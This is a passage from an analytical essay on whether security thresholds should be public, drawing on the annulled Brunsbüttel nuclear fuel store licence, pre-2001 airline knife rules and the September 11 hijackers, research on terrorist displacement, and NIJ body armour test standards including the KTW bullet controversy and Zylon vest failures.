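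The judges applied this to the airliner study and found several faults. The most prominent was that it left out the Airbus A380. The office said in court that it had not examined the A380 in detail because no airline was flying it in 2003. But the resident produced magazine articles from that year giving its weight, dimensions and fuel capacity, and the judges found press reports that Lufthansa had ordered fifteen in 2001. In *Atomrechtliche Genehmigung* (2012), a ruling about another fuel store, the federal court had already held that an authority must consider foreseeable developments if it has the data for a rough estimate. The Brunsbüttel licence was to run for 40 years, so a threshold based on the aircraft of 2003 would have been out of date for most of that time.

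The office argued that doses from smaller airliners were far below the limit, so doses from the A380 would probably be below it too. The judges rejected this extrapolation. They pointed to possible "cliff edge" effects, where a small change in one value makes the damage jump, and to the office's own rough estimate that replacing an Airbus A340 with an A380 would multiply the effects by 560. They did not think a regulator could simply assume that a building's protection would decline gradually when hit by an aircraft, as the NRC expects a guard force's to.

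The judges also faulted the estimate of how much burning fuel would enter the hall. The experts had used the 80th percentile, so in one crash out of five more fuel would enter than they had allowed for. One of them said they wanted to avoid excessive caution because other assumptions were already cautious, and admitted that no rule prescribed the figure. The judges objected that this left out the worst cases without a technical reason, and noted that the German rules for calculating nuclear accidents cover 95 percent of cases.

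The office had also checked whether a crash would force an evacuation, but not whether fallout on the ground would force people to leave for months or for good, for which the emergency guidelines set separate values. The office said other courts had approved its approach, and the Bayerischer Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Bavaria's higher administrative court, had dismissed residents' suits over the Gundremmingen store in 2006. The Schleswig judges answered that losing one's home for good is at least as serious as a temporary evacuation.

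The judges were much less critical of the redacted passages. The experts' report explained how they had chosen the aircraft's speed and angle of impact, but the office had blacked out the values and even the name of the computer model for the building. The judges found the visible reasoning careful and saw no fault in it, and they may well have been right. But they found every fault in the airliner study through text they could read or through what the office and its experts said in court. They could not have noticed if one of the hidden values had been too low.

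This is fairly good evidence that openness brings outside correction. One resident, using a few magazines, exposed an omission that the office and its experts had defended for years. But he did so without learning the load assumptions. He needed to know which aircraft the office had left out and how it had reasoned, and the office disclosed both during the lawsuit.

The wording of the licence also helped him. The office had stated in it that the airliner crash could not be excluded and was not part of the residual risk. The operator argued that the law had never required the office to study the crash, and that the office had done so to ease public acceptance of new nuclear buildings soon after September 11. The judges ruled that the secret load assumptions, which left the crash out, did not release the office from the duty it had acknowledged in the licence.

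### Why missing proof counted against the authority

The office had argued that if secrecy left the judges unable to decide, neighbours who claim protection must prove the facts on which their claim rests. The operator, also a defendant, went further and argued that the court should dismiss as inadmissible any suit it could not resolve because of lawful secrecy.

The Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht took the opposite view, relying on earlier federal rulings. When the parties cannot establish a decisive fact, that counts against the licensing authority, because the functional reservation makes the executive alone responsible for investigating the risk. Judges who find a gap in that investigation may not fill it themselves. They must annul the licence if the gap affects the person who sued, unless it plainly made no difference. They need not find that the office would have decided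 differently without the mistake, because predicting its decision would also mean taking over its job.

An authority can still save its licence during the trial by doing the missing work and issuing a supplementary decision. The office tried this on the last day of the hearing, when it declared, on the basis of a 2010 study, that the store needed no protection against the A380. According to the office, the study found a dose of 0.0014 millisieverts at the nearest houses. The office had classified the study and gave the judges only a short note of the result.

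The judges left open whether the office was entitled to withhold the study, because the licence was failing on other grounds. If the study had been decisive, they said, the Federal Administrative Court would first have had to examine that question. They doubted the study because it transferred results from smaller aircraft and from other stores instead of calculating a crash at Brunsbüttel. If the 0.0014 figure is right, the building was far safer than the law required, but the judges could not tell from the note whether it was.

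Under the rule about missing proof, an authority that keeps its assumptions secret has to disclose enough to convince the judges or risk losing the licence. The NRC, whose secret documents count only as guidance, faces much less pressure to disclose.

The Schleswig court had refused the office and the operator permission to appeal, and the Federal Administrative Court ended the dispute on 8 January 2015. The state government reported, in an answer published by the state parliament (the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag), that the federal judges had found nothing wrong with the lower court's legal view on armour-piercing weapons. This part of the case depended most directly on the load assumptions, because the office had used them to set the number of attackers and shots.

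The state government also denied that the courts had found the store insufficiently protected. It said they had found that the licensing office had not adequately investigated and assessed certain terrorist risks. That is an accurate reading of the Schleswig judgment on the airliner, but it gives neighbours limited reassurance, because the judges had not found the store safe either.

### A store without a licence

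The casks stayed in the store under the state's supervisory order. On 16 January 2015 the state ministry that supervises the plant ordered the operator to arrange licensed storage without delay and, from April, to report every quarter on its progress, according to the ministry's report to the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag. After the ruling, the environmental group BUND demanded immediate proof that every German fuel store was protected against terrorism, and new licences at all sites, in *Die Aufhebung der Genehmigung für das Zwischenlager Brunsbüttel und die Konsequenzen* (2015).

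The operator applied for a new licence in November 2015. Five years later, federal and state officials were blaming each other for the delay. In *The situation at the storage facility at Brunsbüttel* (2020), the Federal Office for the Safety of Nuclear Waste Management (BASE), which had taken over the licensing, objected to the state's open-ended order and said the minister should make the operator hand in the missing documents. The paper also describes an application for a temporary licence, which would have allowed up to 20 casks for five years. BASE's summary assessment for the full licence, *Standort-Zwischenlager Brunsbüttel* (2025), is dated 26 September 2025, almost ten years after the operator applied for it.

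It is unclear whether the lawsuit made the store more secure. By the time of the 2013 judgment, the operator had already taken temporary security measures and applied to strengthen the building. The licensing office told the court that these measures came from a regular review in which officials had changed their minds about other kinds of attack, not from the resident's scenarios. As a side effect, the office said, the measures made it practically impossible to fire at the casks from inside the hall. If the office's account is true, cleared officials corrected their own secret specification while the lawsuit was still running. The suit did force the office to issue a formal decision on the A380, and it set a standard that authorities had to consider in later licences.

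### The amendment of 2021

The federal government responded with a draft amendment, the *Entwurf eines Siebzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes*, to define more precisely what "the required protection" means. It cited the courts' view that the judgement is difficult, full of uncertainty and primarily a matter for the executive. The Bundestag passed the *Siebzehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* on 10 June 2021.

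Opponents thought the amendment would leave neighbours with a right to sue but almost no chance of winning. Ulrich Wollenteit, the lawyer who had brought the Brunsbüttel suit, considered it unconstitutional. Critics argued that courts could now overturn an assessment only if it was arbitrary, so residents would have to trust the authorities. The Schleswig judges had also accepted the executive's functional reservation, but they still asked whether the office had investigated thoroughly enough, and they annulled the licence because it had not. Dickel (2021), *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Siebzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes*, told the Bundestag's environment committee on behalf of BUND that the bill raised problems for the rule of law.

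Herbert Posser, a lawyer who submitted an expert opinion to the same committee, defended the bill. He argued that the elected legislature was giving the authority's assessment the force of law and taking political responsibility for it, as the Federal Administrative Court had long wanted. In his view, this satisfied the constitutional guarantee that people can go to court against the state. A parliament is better placed than a court to decide how much risk a country should accept, so the argument has some force, but voters can hold a parliament responsible for a threshold only if they can find out roughly what it is.

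The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, wanted a different remedy. Under the ordinary rules, the Federal Administrative Court can examine a withheld file behind closed doors, but only to decide whether the authority may keep it secret. If the authority may, the judges hearing the suit must do without the file, for example by questioning experts. The Bundesrat proposed letting these judges see the file while keeping it from the resident and his lawyers. Its environment committee was still asking for such a rule, a new section 44a, in the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2021), after the Bundestag had passed the amendment.

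This would have made the judges cleared reviewers with more power than GAO's auditors, because judges can annul a licence and auditors can only recommend changes. But opponents of the amendment called the proposal a bad compromise. Judges allowed to correct only arbitrary decisions could read the secret file, conclude that the assumed number of attackers was too low, and still have to uphold the licence.

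## Airport screening before September 2001: a known limit on knife length

Until September 2001, passengers could carry a knife onto an American airliner if its blade was shorter than four inches. The nineteen men who hijacked four airliners on September 11 brought small knives and box cutters, which hold a short razor blade. The hijackings come closer to testing whether attackers exploit a limit they know about than the disputes over nuclear sites, which could not show this because they concerned attacks that nobody had carried out.

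A checkpoint has to let ordinary travellers through with ordinary belongings, so its rules also define what screeners may ignore. An attacker who knew the knife limit could therefore gain by bringing a knife slightly under it. Against a vault rating or a DBT, he would have to bring slightly more than the threshold, which is harder because a smaller knife is easier to get than more gunmen.

### Who set the limit

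The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security at the time, banned "deadly" or "dangerous" articles from cabins but did not count knives under four inches as either. In the Los Angeles Times article *FAA's exception for knives puzzling to some*, published within days of the attacks, an FAA spokeswoman said the limit dated from 1972, when the agency first ordered airlines to screen passengers during a wave of hijackings.

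The airlines ran the checkpoints, often through contractors, and their trade associations issued a manual for screeners, the *Checkpoint Operations Guide*. The 9/11 Commission (2004) found that FAA rules did not expressly prohibit knives with blades under four inches. The guide, which the airlines had developed with the FAA, expressly permitted them.

The guide was stricter than the FAA about box cutters. It was first issued in 1994, and the August 1999 revision, held by the September 11 Digital Archive, lists box cutters, mace and pepper spray among the items not allowed past a checkpoint. In an Associated Press report carried by CBS News, an FAA spokeswoman said that the industry, not the government, required box cutters to be kept off planes. NNBW's *Airlines didn't enforce their own security guidelines on box cutters* reports that a spokesman for the larger airlines' association would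 say only that the FAA had not prohibited them. Each side referred to the other's rules, and both statements seem to be accurate.

The FAA allowed small knives because it did not consider them menacing, most local laws let people carry them, and screeners could not have found them without making the metal detectors much more sensitive. At the time, the detectors responded to objects containing at least as much metal as a .22-calibre handgun. In 1993 officials rejected a proposal to ban knives altogether because it would have caused many more false alarms and longer queues. The limit therefore reflected the detectors' capabilities and the need to avoid delays as well as a judgement about hijackers.

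Anyone could have objected to the limit during those three decades, and stricter rules were easy to find. Federal courts banned pocket knives from their buildings, and the Israeli airline El Al banned them from its cabins. But the Los Angeles Times noted that the many critical reports on aviation security had not treated knives as a major concern. Government investigators had concentrated on whether screeners could find items that were already forbidden, and reported that they often missed even obvious test objects. This counts against the claim that publication brings outside correction, since few of the outsiders who could see the limit seem to have thought it mattered.

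### What the hijackers learned, and how

Between late May and August 2001, the four men who would pilot the hijacked planes, and one of their deputies, flew across the United States as first-class passengers on the same types of aircraft they would later hijack. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Report* (2004) lists two Swiss Army knives that the hijackers' leader, Mohamed Atta, bought at Zurich airport on July 8 and a Leatherman multi-tool that he bought in Florida on August 30.

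There is less evidence about the weapons themselves. In mid-August, members of the group bought small knives that "may actually have been used in the attacks", according to the 9/11 Commission. Two flight attendants on American Airlines Flight 11 phoned the ground during the hijacking and reported stabbings. One also reported mace, and one reported a bomb, which may have been fake. An early FAA summary mentioned a shooting on the plane. The 9/11 Commission's *Notes* reject this as an error, partly because neither attendant mentioned a gun and investigators found no sign that the hijackers had bought one.

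Nobody knows exactly what the hijackers carried through the checkpoints. Logan airport in Boston, where two of the flights began, had no cameras at its checkpoints. Footage from Portland, Maine, where Atta and another hijacker started their journey, suggests that neither man set off the metal detector. At Dulles, near Washington, screeners let all the Flight 77 hijackers through, although video shows alarms, checks with hand-held detectors, and an unidentified object clipped to one man's pocket.

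The main evidence on how the group chose its weapons comes from Ramzi Binalshibh, who passed messages between Atta and al-Qaeda's leaders and met Atta in Spain in July 2001. According to Binalshibh, Atta said that he and two other pilots had carried box cutters on cross-country flights without trouble, and that he did not think they would need other weapons. Atta had also concluded that the best time to storm the cockpit was 10 to 15 minutes after take-off, when the crew typically opened the door for the first time.

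This testimony comes second-hand from a captured conspirator, so it deserves some caution, but it fits the flight records and what attendants reported on the day. The Commission adds that the hijackers "reportedly" had instructions to use items that checkpoints could not detect.

The Commission describes test flights and observation by the plotters, but no study of the rules. If Binalshibh's account is correct, the group chose at least one weapon that the airlines' guide barred. A plotter would have expected screeners to take his box cutter if he had relied on the guide, but not if he had relied on the FAA's limit. Once Atta had carried a box cutter through screening, he did not need either document. The Congressional Research Service (2004) lists "permissive rules regarding small knives" among the weaknesses that the hijackers exploited. The hijackers benefited from those rules, but the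 evidence does not show that the rules guided their choice of weapons.

The group also seems to have ignored other public information about weak defences. In February and April 2001 a Boston television station broadcast investigations of poor screening at Logan, including how easily knives got through. The Commission found no evidence that these reports influenced the choice of airport. It concluded that the hijackers booked long flights, heavy with fuel, that left at about the same time and used the Boeing aircraft they had trained to fly.

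### Would a secret limit have helped?

The FAA could hardly have hidden the limit, because hundreds of millions of people flew each year and had to know what to leave at home. Anyone whose penknife was confiscated or returned by a screener would also have learned something about the rule. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over airport security after the attacks, published a list of forbidden and permitted items in February 2003 and has amended it several times. TSA's *Prohibited Items; Allowing Small Scissors and Small Tools* (2005) even specifies that the blades of pointed scissors may be up to four inches long, measured from the pivot.

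A plotter could also find the limit by buying an air ticket and trying to carry a knife through screening. He risked little if he was caught, because screeners usually gave small knives back, and under the guide they were to let a passenger with a box cutter put it in his checked luggage. An attacker cannot test a nuclear plant this way, because he would have to fight the guards to learn how many gunmen they can defeat.

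The limited secrecy that did exist may have protected the airlines more than the passengers. The retired FAA agent who gave the guide to the September 11 Digital Archive wrote, in a note to its *Exhibit 16 Checkpoint Operators Guide*, that the TSA had blacked out the pages naming box cutters, mace and pepper spray as barred items. He alleges that the government and the airlines wanted to keep the ban from the public. Whatever their motives, a reader without those pages could not tell that screeners were supposed to stop some of the weapons the hijackers reportedly used.

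Random searches would probably have done more than secrecy. The FAA had once required screeners to search carry-on bags by hand, continuously and at random. By 2001 the airlines had either replaced these searches with swabs for traces of explosive or stopped doing them. If screeners had searched one passenger in ten and always found a hidden blade, three men on test flights would have had a 73 percent chance of avoiding a search, and might have concluded that the method was safe. But the chance that all nineteen men would later avoid one would have been about 14 percent. The calculation assumes that screeners would have confiscated what they found and called the police, though they had no reason to do so under the existing rule on small knives.

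### A rule written for another kind of hijacker

The four-inch limit made some sense for the attackers the FAA had in mind. Before September 2001 the agency considered sabotage a greater danger than hijacking because nobody had hijacked a domestic flight for a decade, planes seemed more vulnerable to explosives than to weapons such as firearms, and a bomb would probably kill more people. Jane Garvey, who then headed the FAA, later told the Commission that "the challenge is not formulating attack scenarios" but deciding how to allocate limited resources under uncertainty (Fortune, 2026).

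The FAA expected hijackers to want something, usually asylum or the release of prisoners. Its "Common Strategy" taught crews to accommodate them, land safely and leave the rest to the police or the military. Decades of hijackings supported this advice, since the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. One FAA official told the 9/11 Commission that suicide "wasn't in the game plan". If a crew will comply anyway, a small knife gives a hijacker little more than a claim to have a bomb would.

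Passenger prescreening followed the same assumptions. A computer program selected passengers who might be a risk, along with others at random. It selected ten of the nineteen hijackers, including nine of the ten on the two American Airlines flights. But selected passengers received no extra search of their bodies or hand luggage. The airline only screened their checked bags for explosives or kept the bags off the plane until the passengers had boarded. In Portland, staff held Atta's luggage until he had boarded. Holding the bags would stop a bomber who checked a suitcase and left the airport, but it could not stop an attacker who intended to die on the plane.

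A stricter knife rule might therefore have made little difference. The hijackers could still have threatened to set off a bomb, and their plan depended on crews who would open the cockpit door or leave it unlocked. The Commission judged that even a stronger door would not have changed much under the Common Strategy. In early 2001 the head of the pilots' union's security committee said that he would open a door built like a vault if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck.

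The assumption about hijackers failed within two hours. On the fourth plane, United Airlines Flight 93, the hijackers' blades were no longer than those on the other planes, but the passengers learned of the earlier crashes, understood what kind of attack they faced, and fought back. The hijackers crashed the plane in a Pennsylvania field before it could reach Washington.

Passengers could see from the published four-inch limit which knives they could carry, but the limit was of little use to critics because it did not reveal that the FAA was assuming a hijacker who wanted to live. A critic who knew only the number would probably have argued about inches. To challenge the assumption, he needed a description of the attacker. Publishing one would have given a suicidal hijacker very little that he could not learn from newspaper accounts of earlier hijackings.

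A later dispute over the TSA's public list shows that outsiders can challenge an authority's assumptions when it explains them. In March 2013 the agency announced that it would allow folding knives with non-locking blades under 2.36 inches long and half an inch wide, so that screeners could concentrate on "threats that can cause catastrophic damage to an aircraft". The Los Angeles Times' *TSA to allow small knives on planes* (2013) quoted the agency citing hardened cockpit doors, armed air marshals and pilots, and crew trained in self-defence. Flight attendants objected that they would be on the unprotected side of the door. Members of Congress and families of attendants who had died on September 11 also protested. The agency then dropped the plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TSA to continue prohibiting carry-on pocket knives on planes*.

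The public list made this correction possible. Whether it improved security depends on which attacks screening is meant to prevent. The TSA may well have been right that a small knife could no longer bring down an airliner, but the flight attendants were asking for protection against an attacker who only wanted to stab somebody.

### Where hijackers went after metal detectors

The FAA's limit came in with passenger screening, which by itself changed what terrorists did. The economist William Landes found in 1978 that hijackings in the United States fell sharply after airports installed metal detectors in 1973. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler then studied what terrorists did instead. Enders explained in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that they started from the idea that a terrorist group economises on scarce resources much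 as a firm does, so when one kind of attack takes more resources, the group moves to a similar kind.

Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared attacks before and after four American policies introduced between 1973 and 1986: metal detectors, better embassy security, tougher laws against terrorism and the bombing of Libya. Metal detectors were the most successful, but a fall in hijackings alone cannot show whether the same people took up kidnapping.

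Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, therefore analysed several types of attack together, using quarterly counts of transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They combined two statistical techniques. A vector autoregression predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type, and an intervention analysis adds a variable that changes when a policy begins. In general form, the model is:

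y(t) = a + A₁y(t−1) + … + Aₚy(t−p) + Bd(t) + e(t)

Here y(t) lists the number of attacks of each type, such as hijackings and kidnappings, in quarter t. The A terms capture how past attacks of one type affect later attacks of the others. Each entry in d(t) is 0 before a policy starts and 1 afterwards, and B measures each policy's direct effect on each type of attack. The unexplained remainder is e(t). If a policy's entry in B were negative for hijackings and positive for kidnappings, that would suggest that terrorists had switched from hijacking to kidnapping.

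Metal detectors reduced hijackings and also incidents involving diplomats, but they increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnappings and the seizure of buildings. Fortifying embassies reduced seizures of buildings in the long run but was followed by more assassinations, apparently because terrorists who could no longer easily take over an embassy attacked its staff elsewhere. Sandler has concluded, in work described by the US National Science Foundation, that attacking people instead of protected buildings may have meant fewer incidents but more deaths.

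This is good evidence of displacement, but it has limits. The 21 years of data provide only 84 quarterly observations for estimating many interacting effects. Other things also changed around the same dates. In February 1973, weeks after American airports began screening every passenger, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which would also have discouraged them. Counting incidents gives a failed kidnapping the same weight as a massacre. The data combine many groups, so the model cannot show whether any particular hijacker became a kidnapper.

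The study's main limitation for the dispute over secrecy is that it compares periods with and without a defence, rather than defences with public and secret thresholds. Terrorists could see the metal detectors without knowing how sensitive they were, so this displacement could have happened without a published threshold.

Later reviews support the narrower finding about hijackings. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, rates metal detectors and passenger screening as "Promising" for reducing them. The rating covers only hijackings, so it doesn't show how much of the gain terrorists cancelled by attacking elsewhere. Lum (2008) reviewed research on counter-terrorism and urged governments to evaluate their programmes far more.

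### Learning by trial

Statistics of this kind can show that attackers adapted, but not how they worked out what to do. *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), by Brian Jackson and eight colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, examines this process through case studies of Palestinian groups, Jemaah Islamiyah in Southeast Asia, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and the Provisional IRA. It matches each group's technical innovations to the government measures they were meant to defeat. The defences covered include surveillance, weapon detectors, blast walls, bomb disposal and forensic science.

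The paper identifies four ways groups respond to a defence. They change how they operate, for example by using disguises. They change their own technology, avoid the defence, or attack it.

Avoidance is displacement in the sense that Enders and Sandler measured. When barriers made it harder for Palestinian groups to get bombers into Israel, the groups fired rockets over the barriers. The Provisional IRA learned by trial in its contest with the British army over radio-controlled bombs. The army jammed the signals that set off the bombs, and the bomb-makers moved to other frequencies and then to other kinds of trigger. They did not need the army's specifications, because they learned that a method no longer worked when a bomb failed to explode.

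These adaptations are more like Atta's test flights than like reading a number and bringing slightly more. The IRA's method took far more resources and risk, since each failed bomb used up materials and could expose somebody, and it also took time. All four of RAND's groups fought for years and had many chances to learn from failure, so they may have been better at adapting than a small cell planning a single attack.

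## Body armour: published test bullets for police, restricted ones for soldiers

A criminal can look up which bullets an American police vest will stop, instead of finding out by trial as the IRA's bomb-makers did. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research arm of the US Justice Department, publishes the type, weight and speed of every bullet it uses to test vests, and its website names the commercial ammunition. But the US Army keeps part of its list of test bullets for soldiers' plates out of public documents.

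The police standard began as advice to buyers. By 1975 dozens of companies were selling soft vests, and few police departments could afford to test them. The Justice Department therefore tested them itself and told departments what each type would stop.

### Bullets, speeds and dents

Soft armour, which most officers wear under a shirt, consists of layers of strong fibre that catch handgun bullets. Hard armour uses rigid plates and can also stop rifle bullets. Until 2023 a single National Institute of Justice (NIJ) document, Standard 0101.06 of 2008, covered both the bullets and the test procedure. The NIJ then split it in two. *Ballistic Resistance of Body Armor* (2023), or Standard 0101.07, sets out how laboratories must test a vest. *Specification for NIJ Ballistic Protection Levels and Associated Test Threats* (2023), or Standard 0123.00, lists the bullets.

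| Level | Old name | Test bullets |
|---|---|---|
| HG1 | II | 9mm and .357 Magnum handgun bullets |
| HG2 | IIIA | A faster 9mm and a .44 Magnum |
| RF1 | III | Three common rifle bullets |
| RF2 | None | The RF1 bullets and a fourth rifle bullet |
| RF3 | IV | One armour-piercing rifle bullet |

Level HG2, the highest for soft armour, has two test bullets. One is a round-nosed 9mm with a full metal jacket. It weighs 124 grains (8 grams) and travels at 1,470 feet (448 metres) per second. The other is a .44 Magnum hollow point, which spreads out when it hits. It weighs 240 grains (about 16 grams) and travels at 1,430 feet (436 metres) per second.

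The laboratory puts a panel of the vest against a block of modelling clay and fires at it from a test barrel. No bullet may pass through at any speed up to 30 feet per second above the one listed. A vest can also stop a bullet and still let it drive the fabric hard into the wearer's body, so the laboratory measures the dent in the clay. Each dent must be at most 44 millimetres deep. The NIJ also accepts a dent of up to 50 millimetres if the whole set of results for that model, size and bullet satisfies

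average dent + k₁s ≤ 44.0 mm

where s is the standard deviation of the dents and k₁ is a statistical multiplier. A vest with erratic results therefore needs a lower average.

The laboratory also fires at higher speeds to estimate how the chance of penetration rises with speed. At the listed speed this chance must be below 5 percent, so V05, the speed at which 5 percent of bullets would get through, must be higher than the listed speed. The 2023 document had this inequality the wrong way round. The NIJ corrected it in October 2024, after months of reviewing the text with the test laboratories, according to *Implementation of NIJ Standard 0101.07* by Greene, Gardner and colleagues.

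Soft armour can stop bullets faster than the listed speed. Greene and colleagues fired 9mm bullets at one panel of aramid, the type of fibre that includes Kevlar, and estimated that half would get through at 491 metres per second. They also used this panel design for the HG1 test, which has a listed speed of 398 metres per second. An attacker whose handgun bullets are slightly faster than the specification assumes would probably gain little. To be confident of getting through the vest, he would need a different kind of weapon, such as a rifle.

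The NIJ chooses bullets that police forces regard as common threats, rather than the worst ones an officer might meet, so its tests for soft armour include no rifle bullets. Police departments that want rifle protection have to buy plates, which officers find hard to wear all day.

The NIJ lists the test bullets and the test procedure in separate standards, so it can change one without rewriting the other. The NRC also keeps the details of the attacker it specifies in a separate document so it can change them easily, but that document is secret. The NIJ published drafts of both new standards for comment in February 2018, more than five years before it issued them, and anyone can compare the new bullets with the old.

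The NIJ also has to watch for changes in the ammunition. Remington recently altered the jacket of the 9mm bullet that the NIJ uses for both handgun levels, but kept the same product number. Five laboratories and four makers of armour materials helped the NIJ compare the two versions in a test of more than 1,100 shots at 104 panels. The speed at which half the bullets got through changed by 0.1 percent on the aramid panel and rose by 2.6 percent on a polyethylene panel, which means the new bullet was slightly easier for the polyethylene to stop.

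### The 1982 television report

On 8 January 1982 NBC broadcast a report on the KTW, a hard metal handgun bullet with a Teflon coating. Its inventors had designed it so that police could shoot through car engines and barricades. The bullet also went through police vests, and no federal law restricted its sale.

The broadcast upset people on both sides of the later argument about banning the bullet. John Klein, whose company distributed the KTW, had asked NBC not to show the report because he thought criminals would learn about the bullet and about how many officers wore vests. The gun-rights site GunCite (1999) claims that law enforcement officials made the same request. In May 1982 Rudolph Giuliani, then a senior Justice Department official, told Congress that such publicity was "creating a shopping list for professional criminals". According to his testimony (*Statement of Rudolph Giuliani*,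 1982), the department's technicians had known about the KTW for years but had not worried much, because they thought most criminals did not realise that a vest could be beaten.

In the same testimony, Giuliani described the five types of vest in the department's own standard and explained that hard, fast bullets penetrate best, so he was not objecting to publication of the threshold. He refused only to name the other handgun bullets that could beat a vest. This matches the distinction between exact numbers and methods of attack, although the two are close here, because someone who knows which bullets a vest stops, and why, can make a good guess at which ones it will not stop.

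The names were also hard to keep secret. In February 1982 the FBI fired several kinds of handgun bullet at a vest, and the department would discuss the results with Congress only in private. *Armor-Piercing and Exploding Bullets* (1983), the printed hearings of the House Subcommittee on Crime, includes a press article headed "Secret Federal Test Identifies Five 'Cop Killer Bullets'".

Giuliani also feared that police officers who kept hearing about bullets that went through vests would decide that wearing one was pointless, and that this could cause more deaths than the bullets. Departments already struggled to get officers to wear their vests, and some officers had died with theirs in a locker or the boot of a car.

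Mario Biaggi, a New York congressman and former police officer who had been wounded ten times, thought it naive to believe that criminals needed television to learn about ammunition. Gun magazines had advertised armour-piercing bullets for years. Neither he nor Giuliani had evidence of what criminals knew. A February 1982 report in the Colorado Springs Gazette Telegraph gives Giuliani some support. According to the report, few people had paid the bullets much attention before the broadcast, and police said it was uncommon to find criminals with them.

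Biaggi had better evidence that publicity brought action. A police union had told him about the KTW in about 1979, and his attempts to get a government study had failed. Within about ten weeks of the broadcast, Winchester had stopped making metal-piercing handgun cartridges, and DuPont had stopped supplying Teflon to KTW's makers, who had agreed to stop selling through gun shops. Klein complained that the problem could have been solved quietly, but by his own account no federal official had approached him about it before the broadcast, and the Treasury first telephoned a month afterwards.

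Biaggi told the subcommittee that Teflon increased penetration by about 20 percent. The Justice Department found that the coating had "little or no effect" against soft armour, according to NRA-ILA (1999), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. DuPont's decision therefore probably did nothing to protect officers.

Biaggi's bill would have banned any handgun bullet that could pierce 18 layers of Kevlar when fired from a barrel of five inches or less. The Justice Department objected that a ban based on penetration would include popular sporting ammunition. Klein objected that sorting bullets by their effect on vests would give criminals another list of which ones to buy. Congress avoided both problems in the law it passed in 1986 and extended in 1994, which defined the banned bullets mainly by what they are made of, such as steel or tungsten alloy. *Should This Bullet Be Banned?*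 (Krajick, 1983) reports that seven states had already passed their own bans by January 1983.

### Whether criminals learned from it

Klein told the subcommittee about four attacks that he thought the publicity might have caused. In three of them, gunmen shot the victim in the head: an American diplomat in Paris, a Turkish consular official in Los Angeles and a drug agent in Ohio. In the fourth, someone shot a Michigan state trooper between the panels of his vest. He asked whether these were "purely coincidental", and they could easily have been. Klein, who had a business to defend, gave no count of head shots before the broadcast, and the Paris gunman is unlikely to have watched American television that month.

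The evidence on armour-piercing bullets is clearer. Giuliani said the department knew of no case in which an officer wearing a vest had been shot with an armour-piercing handgun bullet. Biaggi said that KTW bullets had killed a Florida highway patrolman and a visiting Canadian officer. Both statements could be true, because Biaggi did not claim that either man was wearing a vest. NRA-ILA (2000) cites a 1997 federal report to Congress as finding that there was still no known case of such a bullet going through a vest and injuring an officer. NRA-ILA was campaigning against further bans, but its account agrees with the Justice Department's 1982 statement.

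This suggests that the broadcast did not lead to the attacks Giuliani feared, but it does not show that the information was harmless, because manufacturers and legislators made the bullets harder to get soon after the information became widely known.

Head shots are harder to interpret, because vests raise the share of deaths caused by head wounds even if attackers do not change their aim. Suppose that, without vests, 100 officers would die from gunshots, 60 from torso wounds and 40 from head wounds. If vests prevent half the torso deaths, 70 officers die and the share killed by head wounds rises from 40 to 57 percent. A rising share would therefore be weak evidence that criminals had learned about vests. Even a rise in the number of head shots could have other causes, such as more shootings or shootings at closer range.

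Figures on weapons also don't show what a gunman knew. Greene, Horlick and colleagues, in *NIJ Standards for Ballistic Resistance of Body Armor*, used FBI data to count 1,773 officers whom attackers killed with firearms between 1987 and 2019. Handguns accounted for at least 1,320 of these deaths, or about three-quarters. Attackers in the remaining cases did not necessarily choose a gun to beat the armour, because some of the victims were not wearing vests.

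If many attackers were planning around the vest, rifles should be more common, since they beat soft armour easily and the NIJ publishes that fact. Giuliani said handguns were popular because criminals can hide them. Most people who shoot at police officers probably use the gun they already have, often in an unplanned encounter. A published threshold can help only an attacker who has time to choose his weapon. An assassin may have time, which is why Giuliani mentioned the president's safety as well as police officers'. To tell whether an attacker used knowledge of the vest or beat it by chance, a researcher would need to know what he believed about it and whether that belief affected his choice of weapon or where he aimed.

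### The failure of Zylon vests

In 2003 a bullet went through the front of a police officer's vest in Forest Hills, Pennsylvania, and seriously injured him. The vest contained Zylon, a strong synthetic fibre. A fact sheet for the National Institute of Justice (NIJ)'s *Third Status Report to the Attorney General on Body Armor Safety Initiative* describes the shooting as the first confirmed case in which a vest model that met the NIJ standard failed against a bullet it should have stopped.

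People could recognise this as a failure because the threshold was public. If the NIJ had kept its test bullets secret, an injured officer or his department could not have told whether the vest was defective or the bullet was too powerful. The manufacturer would have known, but it had a stake in the answer.

The cause was hard to find. *Body Armor*, an article in the NIJ's journal, reports that in one early series the institute fired 192 shots at 32 panels and none went through. The Justice Department had begun a wider investigation in November 2003, for which the NIJ collected used vests from police departments across the country.

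In August 2005, the National Institute of Justice (2005) published the results of firing six shots at each of 103 used vests containing Zylon. At least one bullet penetrated 60 of them, or 58 percent. Of the 43 that stopped every bullet, 91 percent had dents deeper than the standard allows. Only four of the 103 vests met the standard for new armour. Manufacturers sold extra panels as upgrade kits, which improved the old vests but did not bring them up to the level of new ones. The sample came from whichever departments supplied vests, so 58 percent is not necessarily the failure rate for all the Zylon vests then in use, but a biased sample could not fully explain such poor results.

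Zylon weakens with environmental exposure. Yarn from the back panel of the Forest Hills vest was up to 30 percent weaker than yarn from new armour, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Body Armor Research and Evaluation Results Regarding Zylon-Based Bullet Resistant Armor* (2007). The vests had passed when new, and no standard had required proof that they would still pass after years of wear. The specification of the attacker was adequate, and the fault was in the product, as with certified computer chips later found to contain hidden faults.

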